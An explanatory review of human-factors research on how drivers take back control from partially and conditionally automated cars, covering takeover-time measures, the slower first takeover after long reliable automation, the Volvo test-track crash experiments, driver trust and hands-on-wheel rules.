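# Drivers' first takeover after long periods of reliable automated driving

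## What does it mean for a driver to take over from an automated car?

In a takeover, a driver steers, brakes or presses a button to resume control of a car that has been driving itself. Cars that can steer and keep their speed for long stretches still need a person to step in when they reach their limits, and a person who has had nothing to do for half an hour may be poorly prepared to do so. Human factors researchers, who study how people and machines work together, have therefore staged many takeovers. The first takeover, which comes after the automation has worked without trouble, is of particular interest.

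In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) analysed an experiment on a Swedish test track. Seventy-six people each sat at the wheel of a Volvo for 30 minutes while the car, as far as they could tell, drove itself behind another vehicle at up to 70 km/h. The experimenters had told them to watch the road throughout and to intervene when needed, for instance if there was an object in the lane. They had no need to intervene until the end of the 30 minutes, when the vehicle ahead changed lane and uncovered a stationary object, either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. The object was about 60 metres in front, or about three seconds away at 70 km/h. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning, and 21 of the 76 drivers hit the object.

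### What the car asks of the driver

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that defines six levels of driving automation, from none (Level 0) to full (Level 5). Takeover research mostly concerns Levels 2 and 3.

Under partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed. The driver remains responsible for everything else, especially noticing and responding to what happens on the road, because the system recognises only some of the events it may encounter. The driver has to watch the road the whole time and take over immediately when needed.

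Under conditional automation (Level 3), the car does all of the driving while certain conditions hold. SAE International's example is slow, stop-and-go motorway traffic. The driver may look away and do something else, such as read or use a phone, but must take over when the car signals them to. *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 3 as the system driving while the person must be available on request.

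An automation level describes what the maker designed the system to do, regardless of what the person in the seat is doing. Someone who reads a phone under partial automation is still the driver and is neglecting the job of driving. The two levels can feel much alike from behind the wheel until something goes wrong.

A takeover request is an alert from the car that the driver must resume control. A conditionally automated car must give one when it is about to leave the conditions it can handle or when its driving system develops a fault, and must do so early enough for the driver to respond. A partially automated car may sound a collision warning, display a message that it has switched off, or give no alert.

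An automated car may fail to respond correctly because of a silent failure or a system limitation. In a silent failure, the automation malfunctions without alerting the driver, as when a camera fault lets the car drift out of its lane. In a system limitation, the automation works as intended but encounters a situation it was not built to handle, such as the object on the Swedish track. Pipkorn and colleagues distinguish between the two. The distinction matters somewhat in practice because a driver can in principle learn about a limitation from the manual, but not when a sensor will fail. In the moment, the driver faces the same problem in both cases. The term "unprompted event" covers any silent failure or system limitation that the driver must notice without an alert.

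Unprompted events also vary in how well a driver can anticipate them from the road. *Human Automation Coordination* (Hopkins, 2019), a simulator experiment at the University of Toronto, separated failures with cues outside the car from unpredictable ones. Drivers who see worn lane markings ahead have some reason to expect trouble if their car steers by them, but they have no reason to expect a sensor to fail on a clear road.

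With conditional automation, a driver may still have to take over without a request from the car. SAE International expects the driver to react unprompted to an obvious mechanical fault, such as a broken suspension part, and the software that should detect a fault may also fail.

### The stages of a takeover, and how researchers time them

Suppose a driver is reading a message on her phone in a conditionally automated car when the takeover request sounds. She has to notice the sound and realise that it concerns her. She looks up at the road and works out what is wrong and where she could go. Her lane is closed ahead, and there is a lorry to the left. She puts her hands back on the wheel and a foot back on the pedals, and steers or brakes.

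These steps overlap, and drivers may put their hands on the wheel before they have made sense of the scene. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, cites two studies in which the time drivers needed to get physically ready hardly changed from one situation to another, so getting ready in this sense may be close to a reflex.

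In an unprompted event, no sound alerts the driver, so the first step, noticing, is the most likely to fail. The only signals are the feel of the car and the view ahead, including looming, the growth of an object's image on the eye as the car approaches it. In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, a study of airline and other pilots, Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) divide the response to an unexpected event into noticing, diagnosing and responding. They argue that surprise can slow all three, but that the bigger danger is that the person never notices the event.

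The common measures each cover a different stretch of the sequence.

| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First glance back | Request or critical event | Eyes reach the road | Noticing and looking |
| Hands-on time | Request or critical event | A hand touches the wheel | Getting ready, perhaps before understanding |
| Takeover time | Request or critical event | First intervention | Everything up to the first action |
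| Time budget | Request or critical event | Collision, or the limit of the system | The time available, whether or not the driver uses it |
| Eyes-off-road time | Eyes leave the road ahead | Eyes return | Inattention, in a single glance or added up over a drive |

Takeover time is the number of seconds from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the driver's first intervention. Liang and colleagues explain that some researchers count the first sign of readiness as the intervention, such as a hand on the wheel or the press of a button, while others wait for a deliberate input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than two degrees or a press of the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent of its travel. A driver who grabs the wheel after one second and steers after three therefore has a takeover time of one second by the first definition and three by the second. If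 getting ready is close to a reflex, a study that stops timing when the driver's hands reach the wheel may miss most of the delay that matters.

The starting point for measuring takeover time can be just as hard to choose when the car makes no request. On the Swedish track, the object first came into view about 11 seconds before the car would reach it, as the road passed over a crest. The vehicle in front then hid it until about three seconds before the car would reach it. A driver who steered one second before the object had a takeover time of ten seconds from the first sighting and two seconds from the second. Pipkorn and colleagues avoided this problem by counting backwards from when the car hit or passed the object. They used video to identify when the driver first looked surprised, put a hand on the wheel and began to steer, and a pedal signal to identify braking.

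Some drivers never intervene. They have no takeover time, so an average that leaves them out describes only the drivers who intervened. Pipkorn and colleagues included these drivers by using the moment they reached the object as their takeover time. Other studies may handle them differently, which is one reason to read an average takeover time alongside the number of crashes.

Whether a takeover is fast enough depends on the time budget, which is the time between the request or event and the collision or system limit. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases in which the mean takeover time was 2.7 seconds. With a budget of three seconds, that would leave almost no time for the car to change course. Some drivers would need even longer, since takeover times typically have a long tail well above the mean.

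### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

Takeover time records when the driver acted. It does not tell us whether the action was any good. Takeover quality is how safe the intervention was, and researchers judge it by crashes, swerving, hard braking, lane departures and the smallest time to collision. The last of these has a simple formula:

time to collision = distance to the object ÷ speed at which that distance is shrinking

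A car moving at 10 metres per second towards a stopped vehicle 20 metres ahead has a time to collision of two seconds. The shortest time to collision during a takeover measures how close the driver came to crashing.

A driver can take over quickly but badly, so takeover time alone doesn't show how well the driver took over. For example, two drivers might each get a takeover request seven seconds before a closed lane. One wrenches the wheel after a second, without looking, and swerves into the path of a car alongside. The other takes three seconds, checks the mirror and changes lane smoothly.

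According to Liang and colleagues, tight time budgets can make takeovers both quick and poor, because drivers under pressure tend to overreact. With longer budgets, drivers generally respond more slowly but drive better, up to a point. So a short takeover time may reflect how urgent the situation was as much as how alert the driver was, and comparing times between experiments with different budgets is risky. Traffic also affects takeover times. In a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues, whose figures the review reproduces, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic. They probably spent some of the extra time checking the cars around them, as they should.

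A slower first input still leaves less time for the manoeuvre when the time budget is fixed. Measures of takeover quality also need careful interpretation. Hard braking usually counts as poor performance, but it may be the right response to a stationary object three seconds ahead.

### The first-failure effect

The first-failure effect is a worse response to the first failure after a run of faultless automation than to later failures. An experiment that puts the same drivers through several failures can test for the effect directly by comparing each driver's first response with the later ones. An experiment that stages only one failure, like the one with the Volvo, can show how many drivers crash at a first failure, but not whether they would have done better at a second.

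When later takeovers go better, there are several possible reasons. After the first failure, the driver knows that the car can fail, has practised the manoeuvre once, and may recognise the same hazard if it recurs.

Researchers knew of the effect from monitoring and aviation studies before they studied it in cars. Wickens and colleagues pooled results from flight-simulator studies and found that pilots missed 50 per cent of first unexpected events outside the window, such as an aircraft on the runway, against 23 per cent of later ones. For events inside the cockpit, they missed 41 per cent in both cases. Surprise may not explain the whole gap outside the window, since more of the first-event studies used a display that drew pilots' eyes down into the cockpit. Drivers, unlike pilots, may have only seconds to respond and have usually had no training in supervising automation.

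*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of monitoring research, links complacency to situations in which manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. A driver who uses a phone while the car drives itself is in much the same situation.

### Simulator, test track and public road

A driving simulator is the easiest place to compare a first failure with later ones, because researchers can stage any hazard, repeat it exactly for every participant and let people crash. But participants know they are in no real danger, so they may take more chances or pay less attention than they would on a road.

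Takeover times may also differ between simulators and real cars. Liang and colleagues compared the 2.7-second average from the research literature, where simulators are common, with a 1.1-second average they calculated from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. The whole gap shouldn't be attributed to simulators, because the manufacturers' drivers were probably test drivers watching for trouble, very unlike an owner after a long, uneventful trip.

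Test-track experiments often use a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle, a real car that seems automated to the participant but is controlled by a hidden or rear-seat driver. The Volvo was one of these, with a safety driver in the back seat. Participants feel real speed and movement, and researchers can have the "automation" drive perfectly for exactly 30 minutes and then ignore an obstacle, which would be hard to arrange with a production system.

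The hazard, however, has to be something a car can safely hit. Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge that their track had no other traffic, that participants knew they were in a study and that a test leader was in the car with them. Some participants may have assumed that the people in the back would not let anything bad happen. The researchers doubt that anyone could make such a test much more realistic without raising ethical problems over the risk of a crash. Such a surprise also works properly only once per person. This is a good reason to stage a single failure, but it makes a first-failure effect hard to measure.

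Researchers can follow drivers on public roads, sometimes for weeks, and record their eyes-off-road time and any takeovers. But they cannot put an obstacle in the lane, and dangerous failures are rare and each happens under different conditions. Road studies are therefore better for studying how attention changes with use than for measuring what a driver does in the last three seconds before a collision.

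## How much slower is the first takeover than later ones?

Drivers take over an average of 1.00 second faster the second time than the first, according to the largest analysis of the question, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 studies. The mean takeover time across those studies was 2.72 seconds, so the gap is more than a third of a typical takeover. That mean is based on 520 group averages, not single takeovers, from 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators.

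At 120 km/h a car covers 33 metres in a second. Suppose two drivers approach a stationary lorry at that speed and both brake at 8 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop on a dry road. One starts braking just in time to stop at the lorry's bumper. The other starts a second later and has 33 metres less in which to slow down. The late driver hits the lorry at

impact speed = √(2 × deceleration × initial speed × delay) = √(2 × 8 × 33.3 × 1) ≈ 23 m/s

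or about 83 km/h. Many takeovers leave far more room than this, and a delay of a second may then do no harm.

### How Zhang and colleagues arrived at one second

Average takeover times in the 129 studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because some situations were much more urgent than others. Comparing first takeovers in one laboratory with second takeovers in another would therefore mean little. Zhang and colleagues instead looked within each study for two conditions that differed in one respect and subtracted one mean takeover time from the other. They then averaged the differences over all the studies that offered the same comparison:

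average difference = (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₖ) ÷ k

D is the mean time of the second takeover minus that of the first in one study, and k is the number of studies. Every study had equal weight, so an experiment with 20 drivers counted as much as one with more than 100. The comparison included drivers who took over twice in one session and drivers who repeated the same scenario in another session.

Each comparison uses only 4 to 17 of the 129 studies, depending on the topic. The one-second gap between first and second takeovers comes from between 6 and 17 studies, because it was statistically significant and fewer than six could not have met the usual 5 per cent threshold. If order made no difference, the chance that six studies would all point the same way is 2 × 0.5⁶, or about 3 per cent. With five studies it is about 6 per cent. These studies are reasonable evidence that second takeovers are faster,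 but the exact size of the gap could easily change as more studies appear.

The evidence for the one-second gap comes only from the paper's within-study comparison. The abstract also credits the result to a set of correlations across studies and to a statistical model that combines the two approaches, but neither could have detected an effect of prior takeover experience. The correlations cover 18 features of the studies, such as the drivers' age and the type of alert, but not that experience. Zhang and colleagues chose the model's variables from the same 18.

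That comparison suits the question best of the three because the laboratory and the drivers stay the same. But while researchers can randomize the order in which a driver hears different types of alert, a first takeover always comes before a second. The difference between them may therefore also reflect anything else that changes during a session, such as tiredness or familiarity with the simulator.

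The true gap could also be larger than the average. Zhang and colleagues point out that the published means leave out drivers who never reacted. If more drivers fail to react the first time than the second, the comparison is missing the slowest first responses. The average also isn't specific to first takeovers after a long flawless run. Zhang and colleagues couldn't include how long the automation had been driving, because too many papers didn't report it.

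In the same within-study analysis, holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds to the mean takeover time, while doing a visual task hands-free added 0.29 seconds. Having taken over once before thus seems to shorten the takeover time by about as much as not holding a device.

### Later takeovers keep getting faster, by less each time

Comparing only the first and second takeovers can't show whether drivers keep improving. In *Modeling take-over performance in level 3 conditionally automated vehicles*, Gold, Happee and Bengler (2017) addressed this with 753 takeovers from six simulator experiments. They fitted regression models, which estimate how much each factor contributes to the outcome, and checked them against 729 takeovers from five other experiments. Repetition was among the strongest influences, along with the time budget and traffic density. The driver's age, the lane and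 the non-driving task had much less influence.

An earlier version of the model, in Gold (2016), in *Modeling of Take-Over Performance in Highly Automated Vehicle Guidance*, a doctoral thesis that also draws on 753 takeovers from six experiments, gives the effect of repetition as

change in takeover time = −0.630 × ln(n) seconds

where ln is the natural logarithm. If n is 1 at a driver's first takeover, the change there is zero, and the saving then grows quickly at first and slowly later. The middle column of the table follows directly from the equation. The right-hand column gives the difference between the first takeover and the average of all n, which matters for reading published averages.

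| Number of takeovers (n) | Time saved at the nth, compared with the first | How much slower the first is than the average of all n |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.44 s | 0.22 s |
| 3 | 0.69 s | 0.38 s |
| 4 | 0.87 s | 0.50 s |
| 5 | 1.01 s | 0.60 s |
| 10 | 1.45 s | 0.95 s |

On this model, drivers are less than half a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and they need five takeovers to reach the one-second improvement that Zhang and colleagues found at the second takeover. The two estimates are closer than they look, because Gold assumed before fitting the equation that learning follows a logarithmic curve. If takeover times dropped sharply after the first takeover and changed little afterwards, the curve would spread that drop over several takeovers. In one of the six experiments, drivers had also practised so much that the researchers recorded their ninth to twentieth takeovers.

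Gold warns that the size of the reduction in takeover time with repetition is uncertain. Repetition and time budget were correlated across the experiments, so part of the effect attributed to one may be due to the other. Individual takeovers also varied widely, and the model's typical error was 0.87 seconds, about twice the improvement it predicts from the first takeover to the second.

A virtual-reality experiment provides weaker evidence of the same effect. In *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality*, Ansar and Farooq (2024) recorded 304 takeovers by 104 people wearing headsets. The car requested some of the takeovers, and drivers chose when to make the others. For requested takeovers, Ansar and Farooq classed any reaction slower than 3.55 seconds as unsafe. Participants who had been through a change of control before had a hazard ratio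 of 2.34, meaning that at any given moment they were more than twice as likely as the others to complete a safe takeover. Ansar and Farooq call the reduction in risk notable in their abstract, but their results table does not mark this factor as statistically significant, though it marks others. They also excluded attempts that ended in a crash, where inexperience might have mattered most.

Participants knew the procedure and what they would have to do, and they reacted in 2.63 seconds on average. To estimate how long a surprised driver would take, Ansar and Farooq multiplied this average by 1.35, a correction factor from earlier work on response times and road design, which gave the 3.55-second threshold. The correction adds 0.92 seconds, close to the gap that Zhang and colleagues found. But the agreement may be a coincidence, because Ansar and Farooq borrowed the allowance for surprise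 and did not measure it.

### Repeated takeovers on public roads

Results from road studies are more mixed. Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues (2023), in *Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*, had 20 people drive a Wizard-of-Oz vehicle through rush-hour traffic in the San Francisco Bay Area. The takeovers were not urgent, and drivers could do other things while the automation was on. They resumed control faster with exposure, but most also began to engage in non-driving tasks to some extent. Such tasks usually slow takeovers, so the benefit of practice may be larger than the measured improvement, although the researchers could not tell how the tasks affected takeovers in this study.

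The clearest contrary result comes from *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* (Pipkorn, Dozza and Tivesten, 2022). Thirty Volvo employees, none a test driver or directly involved in developing automated driving, rode in a Wizard-of-Oz Volvo in ordinary traffic on a Gothenburg ring road. The automation drove four times, for four to six minutes each time. Each stretch ended with a tone and the message "Autopilot ending", after which the driver had six seconds to switch the automation off by holding two buttons on the steering wheel.

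The researchers coded where each driver was looking every tenth of a second, from 30 seconds before the request to 30 seconds after it. They then compared the four requests by the share of time drivers spent looking at the road ahead. Before the request, drivers looked at the road somewhat more on the first stretch than on the later ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.25). In the six seconds after each request, the median share was between 35 and 37 per cent (p = 0.40). From 15 to 30 seconds after the request, there was weak evidence of a difference (p = 0.05), but it did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.01 that the researchers had set because they were making several comparisons.

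Where drivers looked did not measurably change over four successive takeover requests. This is good evidence against a large effect of repetition on attention in calm, expected handovers. It is weaker evidence about a true first takeover, because the participants had already practised switching the automation on and off several times, both parked and on a short drive, and each lap began with another minute of practice. The road also had no staged hazard, so there was little to surprise them. With only about 28 usable recordings per request, the study could also have missed a modest change.

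Drivers can also take back control before their attention has fully returned to the road. One second after the request, drivers were looking at the road only 8 per cent of the time, because most had turned to the instrument display. Their attention to the road took about 15 seconds to return to the level of manual driving. A driver who has learned the procedure might press the buttons sooner but be just as slow to look at the traffic.

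Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) examined drivers' actions in *Driver response to take-over requests in real traffic*, again with 30 drivers and four requests, and probably from the same drives. The response was more strongly associated with where the driver was looking when the request came than with how many requests the driver had already had. Drivers were already watching the path ahead at 38 per cent of the requests. A driver who is looking at the road at the first request could therefore respond better than one who is reading at the fourth.

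### Are later takeovers better, or only quicker?

Zhang and colleagues analysed takeover time and not quality. Gold's thesis covers both. It models how sharply drivers swerved and braked, using the car's highest sideways acceleration and its hardest deceleration. Both eased with repetition:

reduction in peak sideways acceleration = 0.341 × ln(n) m/s²

reduction in peak braking = 1.226 × ln(n) m/s²

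Peak braking was on average 0.85 m/s² gentler at the second takeover than at the first, and 2.8 m/s² gentler by the tenth. Swerving changed less, by 0.24 m/s² at the second takeover and 0.79 m/s² at the tenth. Drivers in moderately demanding situations tended either to brake fully or not to brake at all, so the fall in average braking probably means that fewer drivers braked fully, rather than that everyone braked a little less.

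In a 2017 simulator experiment by Petermeijer and colleagues, drivers similarly braked less as they experienced more takeovers (cited in Berger, Damm and colleagues, 2026, *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*). Hard braking is sometimes the right response, but drivers in Gold's experiments always faced the same kind of obstacle, so less braking and swerving suggests that they were handling it better. Part of this improvement may come from reacting sooner, because a driver who starts a second earlier has more road left and can brake and steer less sharply. The improvements in quality and takeover time are therefore not entirely separate evidence.

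### What changes between the first takeover and the second

A driver on a second takeover has practised the manoeuvre, knows what the alert sounds like and what it requires, may have met the same hazard before, and may be expecting another event. The difference between first and second takeover times includes the effects of all of these. In Gold's six experiments, two crashed vehicles blocked the lane every time, so a driver on a fourth takeover had already handled the same hazard three times.

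Expectation probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took control 0.54 seconds faster when they could anticipate a request, either because it came at regular intervals or because the traffic or weather made it predictable. That is about half of the one-second difference between the first and second takeovers, but it comes from five or fewer studies, which were not necessarily the ones behind the one-second figure. Subtracting one number from the other therefore would not isolate the effect of learning.

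Drivers may also be slower the first time partly because they are still learning the alert. Berger and colleagues had 45 participants watch videos of a car driving itself and press one of two buttons to change its lane or speed. Some cues indicated which of the two tasks was coming, and others only that a task was coming. Participants responded about 43 milliseconds faster on average with the more informative cues, and this advantage was largest at the start of the experiment and shrank with practice. People may depend less on the information in an alert once they know the routine. The study did not measure a first takeover, because participants practised the laboratory task beforehand and then completed 240 trials.

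Some of Ansar and Farooq's participants decided for themselves when to take over, sometimes more than once, so there was no alert or surprise. Their speed control became steadier, with an index of unsteadiness falling from 0.84 at the first takeover to 0.68 at the second and 0.59 from the third onwards. Their steering did not improve. The averages come from 109, 37 and 14 takeovers respectively, and the people who took over repeatedly may have been more confident from the start. Even so, the pattern suggests that some of the benefit of earlier takeovers comes from practice with the controls rather than from being less surprised.

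When the car gives a request, much of the time drivers save after their first takeover most likely comes from working out what is happening and choosing a response more quickly. In Gold's experiments, drivers took only 0.47 seconds on average to react to the request with their eyes, and this varied little, so faster eye reactions can't account for a saving of a whole second. Moving the arms takes longer, and in another experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, it took longer than perceiving and thinking about the request. But practice doesn't necessarily shorten a long step, and the studies of physical readiness that Liang and colleagues cite found little change from one situation to another. Gold similarly explains that drivers have to reason their way to a solution the first time but can later apply a rule they already know.

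Researchers could separate these influences by changing one at a time. For example, they could let half the drivers hear the alert in a parked car before the first drive, or follow a blocked lane with a different kind of hazard. This matters on real roads because a driver may remember for months how to switch the automation off but is unlikely to keep expecting a failure. If expectation explains most of the one-second gap, a driver whose automation fails once a year may be nearly as slow the second time.

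### Why published averages understate the first response

Of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues collected, 92 used a within-subject design, in which each driver goes through several conditions and so usually takes over several times. This is efficient, because each driver serves as his or her own comparison. But when researchers average those takeovers together, the slow first response makes up only a fraction of the result. If the first takeover is d seconds slower than the others, the others are all equally fast, and each driver takes over k times, then

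first takeover − reported average = d × (k − 1) ÷ k

If the first takeover is one second slower than each later one and each driver makes four, the first is 0.75 seconds slower than the average. In a study that reported a mean of 2.7 seconds, first takeovers would then have taken about 3.45 seconds. On Gold's curve, drivers improve more gradually, and the first takeover is 0.50 seconds slower than the average of four and 0.95 seconds slower than the average of ten.

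*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* notes that researchers often vary the order of conditions to account for people learning during experiments. For example, half the drivers might take over with a sound alert first and a vibrating seat second, and the other half in the reverse order. This makes the comparison between the two alerts fair, because each gets the same share of inexperienced drivers. But it doesn't bring the average closer to a first response, because half of the takeovers with each alert are still second ones.

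Even when a study reports the first takeover separately, that takeover may not be the driver's first. Participants often try out the automation and its alerts before recording starts, for good reasons such as safety on a public road. They did so in Gothenburg and in at least one of Gold's experiments. By the first recorded takeover, these drivers have heard the alert, know how to respond and are waiting for it to sound again.

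## What do drivers do when the automation fails without warning?

When the automation fails without warning, most drivers take over in time, but some act too late and others do nothing. On the Swedish test track, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit an object in their lane, even though all but one kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. Drivers usually did better in simulator studies where researchers told them to expect failures, although they still missed some that were hard to notice.

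In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) think that failures without a takeover request are probably more common in partially automated cars than failures with one. They call all of these silent failures, even when the car does not detect a hazard.

### The Volvo experiments

The crashes happened in three experiments reported in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018). The 106 participants were Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving or as test drivers. In every experiment, after 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed an unexpected stationary object. The experiments differed in how much the researchers told drivers about the car and in how the car reminded them to pay attention.

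The researchers told the 30 drivers in the first experiment only that the car could drive itself for the whole route, that they should supervise it, and that they could override it. Nothing reminded them to watch the road, and 11 looked away for more than eight seconds at least once. One was asleep when the object, an inflatable "balloon car", came into view.

In this experiment the car braked by itself two seconds before it would have hit the balloon car. Six drivers steered away, only one before the braking began. We cannot infer from this how many of the 30 would have crashed without the automatic braking, because many drivers in the later experiments avoided the object after starting to steer with less than two seconds left.

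In the second and third experiments the car neither braked nor gave a warning. The 16 drivers in the second experiment read a two-page manual explaining that the car's sensors had limitations and that drivers had to supervise continuously. The 60 drivers in the third attended a half-hour class, most of them between a day and two weeks beforehand. The class covered the situation they would face, in which the car does not detect an obstacle and the driver has to brake or steer around it.

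Drivers in both experiments also got a reminder on the instrument display if they looked away for too long. Half of those in the third experiment also had to keep their hands on the wheel. The reminders worked. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the object, drivers in these two experiments looked at the path ahead 93 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent in the first experiment.

| Experiment | Object | Hands required on the wheel? | Drivers | Crashes |
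|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Garbage bag | No | 16 | 5 |
| Third | Garbage bag | No | 15 | 4 |
| Third | Balloon car | No | 15 | 3 |
| Third | Garbage bag | Yes | 15 | 4 |
| Third | Balloon car | Yes | 15 | 5 |

A substantial minority of drivers crashed in every group, between 20 and 33 per cent, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant. With only 15 or 16 drivers in a group, one more crash raises the rate by more than six percentage points, so the table is a poor guide to which conditions were safer.

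### What drivers did before reaching the object

Drivers usually looked surprised several seconds before they did anything. In the third experiment, the typical driver first showed surprise about seven and a half seconds before reaching the object, after glimpsing it as the road passed over a crest. The typical driver began to steer only about one and a half seconds before reaching it, when it was less than 30 metres away.

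By then it was almost too late to stop. A car travelling at 70 km/h (19.4 metres per second) and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs

stopping distance = speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 19.4² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 24 metres

The car covers 24 metres in 1.2 seconds. A driver who waits longer than that cannot stop before reaching the object and has to steer around it.

Pipkorn and colleagues timed drivers' responses from video. The 55 drivers who avoided the object all had their hands on the wheel and had started to steer at least a second before they would have hit it. Six of them also braked. Of the 21 who crashed, none braked and seven never touched the wheel. About half never began to steer, and the rest steered too late.

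It is understandable that so few drivers braked. The vehicle in front had just gone around the object, so they could see a way past it, and there was no other traffic on the track. On a busy road, steering into the next lane might have been more dangerous than braking.

All seven drivers who never touched the wheel had encountered the garbage bag, and some of them may have judged that it was safe to hit. Not every crash was a failure to respond in time, since two of the five drivers who crashed in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. The reasons drivers gave included that this was a controlled test and that a collision would probably not have been dangerous.

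But the softness of the bag can't explain the whole result, because drivers in the third experiment hit the balloon car as often as the bag, in 8 cases out of 30 for each. The balloon car startled them about two seconds sooner, probably because it was larger, but they did not begin to steer significantly earlier.

### Which drivers crashed

After the event, the researchers asked drivers to rate on a seven-point scale how much they had trusted the car to handle the situation. Of the 46 who reported high trust, 21 crashed. None of the 26 who reported low trust crashed, and neither did the four in the middle. High-trust drivers typically began to steer 1.1 seconds before reaching the object, and low-trust drivers 1.9 seconds before.

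These figures are weaker evidence that trust leads to crashes than they appear, because drivers reported their trust after the event. Someone who has just sat still while the car hit a bag may explain it by saying they trusted the car, while someone who grabbed the wheel may conclude that they can't have trusted it much. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link as an association, not as proof of a cause. Even among the 46 high-trust drivers, 25 avoided the object.

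What drivers did earlier in the drive is more useful, because the crash cannot have influenced it. Tivesten, Victor and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, went back over the whole drive for 54 of the participants. Three habits were associated with a higher risk of crashing:

- looking at the path ahead too little
- keeping the eyes fixed on the centre of the road, with little looking around
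- being slow to look up after an attention reminder

The first two are nearly opposites, which suggests that drivers can supervise badly in more than one way. Looking ahead too little was the most common problem, and Pipkorn and colleagues report it in about 70 per cent of the drivers who crashed.

Tivesten and colleagues combined measures of all three habits into an algorithm that very accurately identified the drivers who crashed. They suggest that a car with an eye tracker could run the algorithm in real time and limit or switch off the automation when the driver is not engaged. The algorithm was developed on 54 people who all drove the same track, so it may be less accurate for other drivers on other roads.

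Drivers' glances away from the road also qualify the finding that they crashed with their eyes on it. In the third experiment, about half of the drivers who crashed had glanced away between 10 and 15 seconds before the collision, compared with a quarter of those who did not crash. In the last five seconds, 38 per cent of those who crashed had glanced away, compared with 7 per cent of those who did not. Some of the drivers who crashed may therefore have had a less complete picture of what was happening, even though they were looking straight at the object at the end.

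### A poor first response, but no test of a second

The object was the only thing that went wrong for the 60 drivers in the third experiment. Their 16 crashes therefore show a poor first response, but the experiment did not test whether drivers would respond better a second time.

The second experiment comes closer to testing this. About 15 minutes into the drive, the car slowly drifted into the lane to the left. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and the car steered itself back after 8 to 18 seconds. Fifteen minutes later, the drivers encountered the garbage bag, and five of the 16 hit it.

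It is hard to judge learning by comparing the six failures to respond with the five crashes, because a drift and an obstacle are different problems. A better comparison is with the drivers in the third experiment who met the same bag, also without having to keep their hands on the wheel, but had not experienced a drift. Four of those 15 crashed. The earlier failure therefore had no visible benefit, but the groups are small and the drivers in the third experiment were better trained, which could have hidden one.

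Victor and colleagues suggest either that experience of one kind of failure does not carry over to another, or that drivers regained their trust within 15 minutes. It is also possible that drivers who did nothing about the drift became more confident in the car, because they saw it correct the problem by itself.

### Does it help to keep hands on the wheel?

Drivers of the most common partially automated cars are supposed to keep their hands on the wheel, but regulators have begun to relax this rule. The evidence is contradictory on whether having hands on the wheel helps when the automation fails without warning.

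On the Volvo track, 9 of the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, as did 12 of the 46 who did not have to. The third experiment allows a fairer comparison because everyone in it had the same training. In that experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 who did not have to. Drivers who had to hold the wheel also did not steer sooner. They typically began 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, and the others 1.6 seconds before, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

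This is good evidence that holding the wheel does not guarantee a response, but weaker evidence that it makes no difference. With 30 drivers in each group, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a crash rate 16 percentage points lower with hands on the wheel to one 29 points higher. The rule could therefore prevent a fair number of crashes, or cause some, without the effect showing up in this experiment.

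Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) got a very different result in a conference paper. Their partially automated car failed without warning and began to drift out of its lane. Drivers with their hands on the wheel first steered after 3.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.5 seconds for drivers with their hands off. Every hands-on driver acted before the car crossed the lane boundary.

The most likely reason for the disagreement is the type of failure. A driver holding the wheel may feel that the car is no longer steering properly, and so notice a drift sooner. When the car is heading for an obstacle it hasn't detected, it holds its lane until impact, so the driver feels nothing unusual. The driver has to see the problem and decide to act, and holding the wheel doesn't help with either.

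The timings support this, because reaching for the wheel explains only a small part of the hands-on drivers' advantage. Among the low-trust drivers on the Volvo track, those who started with their hands off typically touched the wheel 2.4 seconds before the object, and the group as a whole typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before it. These times suggest that drivers need about half a second to start steering once they touch the wheel, or perhaps a second including the reach. Hussain and colleagues found a gap of 4.8 seconds between hands-on and hands-off drivers, most of which must have come from the hands-off drivers noticing the drift later.

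Other results with drifting cars are consistent with this. Pipkorn and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers who ignored reminders to look at the road then had to put their hands on the wheel. This requirement helped more of them deal successfully with a silent lane drift. In the second Volvo experiment, where drivers could keep their hands off the wheel, six of 16 let the car drift for at least eight seconds without steering back. This fits the slow average that Hussain and colleagues found for hands-off drivers.

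None of these experiments varied both hand position and the type of failure, so the explanation remains untested. The studies also differed in their instructions, cars and measures. A direct test would expose one group to a drift and another to an undetected obstacle, with hands-on and hands-off drivers in each group and everything else the same. If the explanation is right, having hands on the wheel should help a great deal with the drift and hardly at all with the obstacle.

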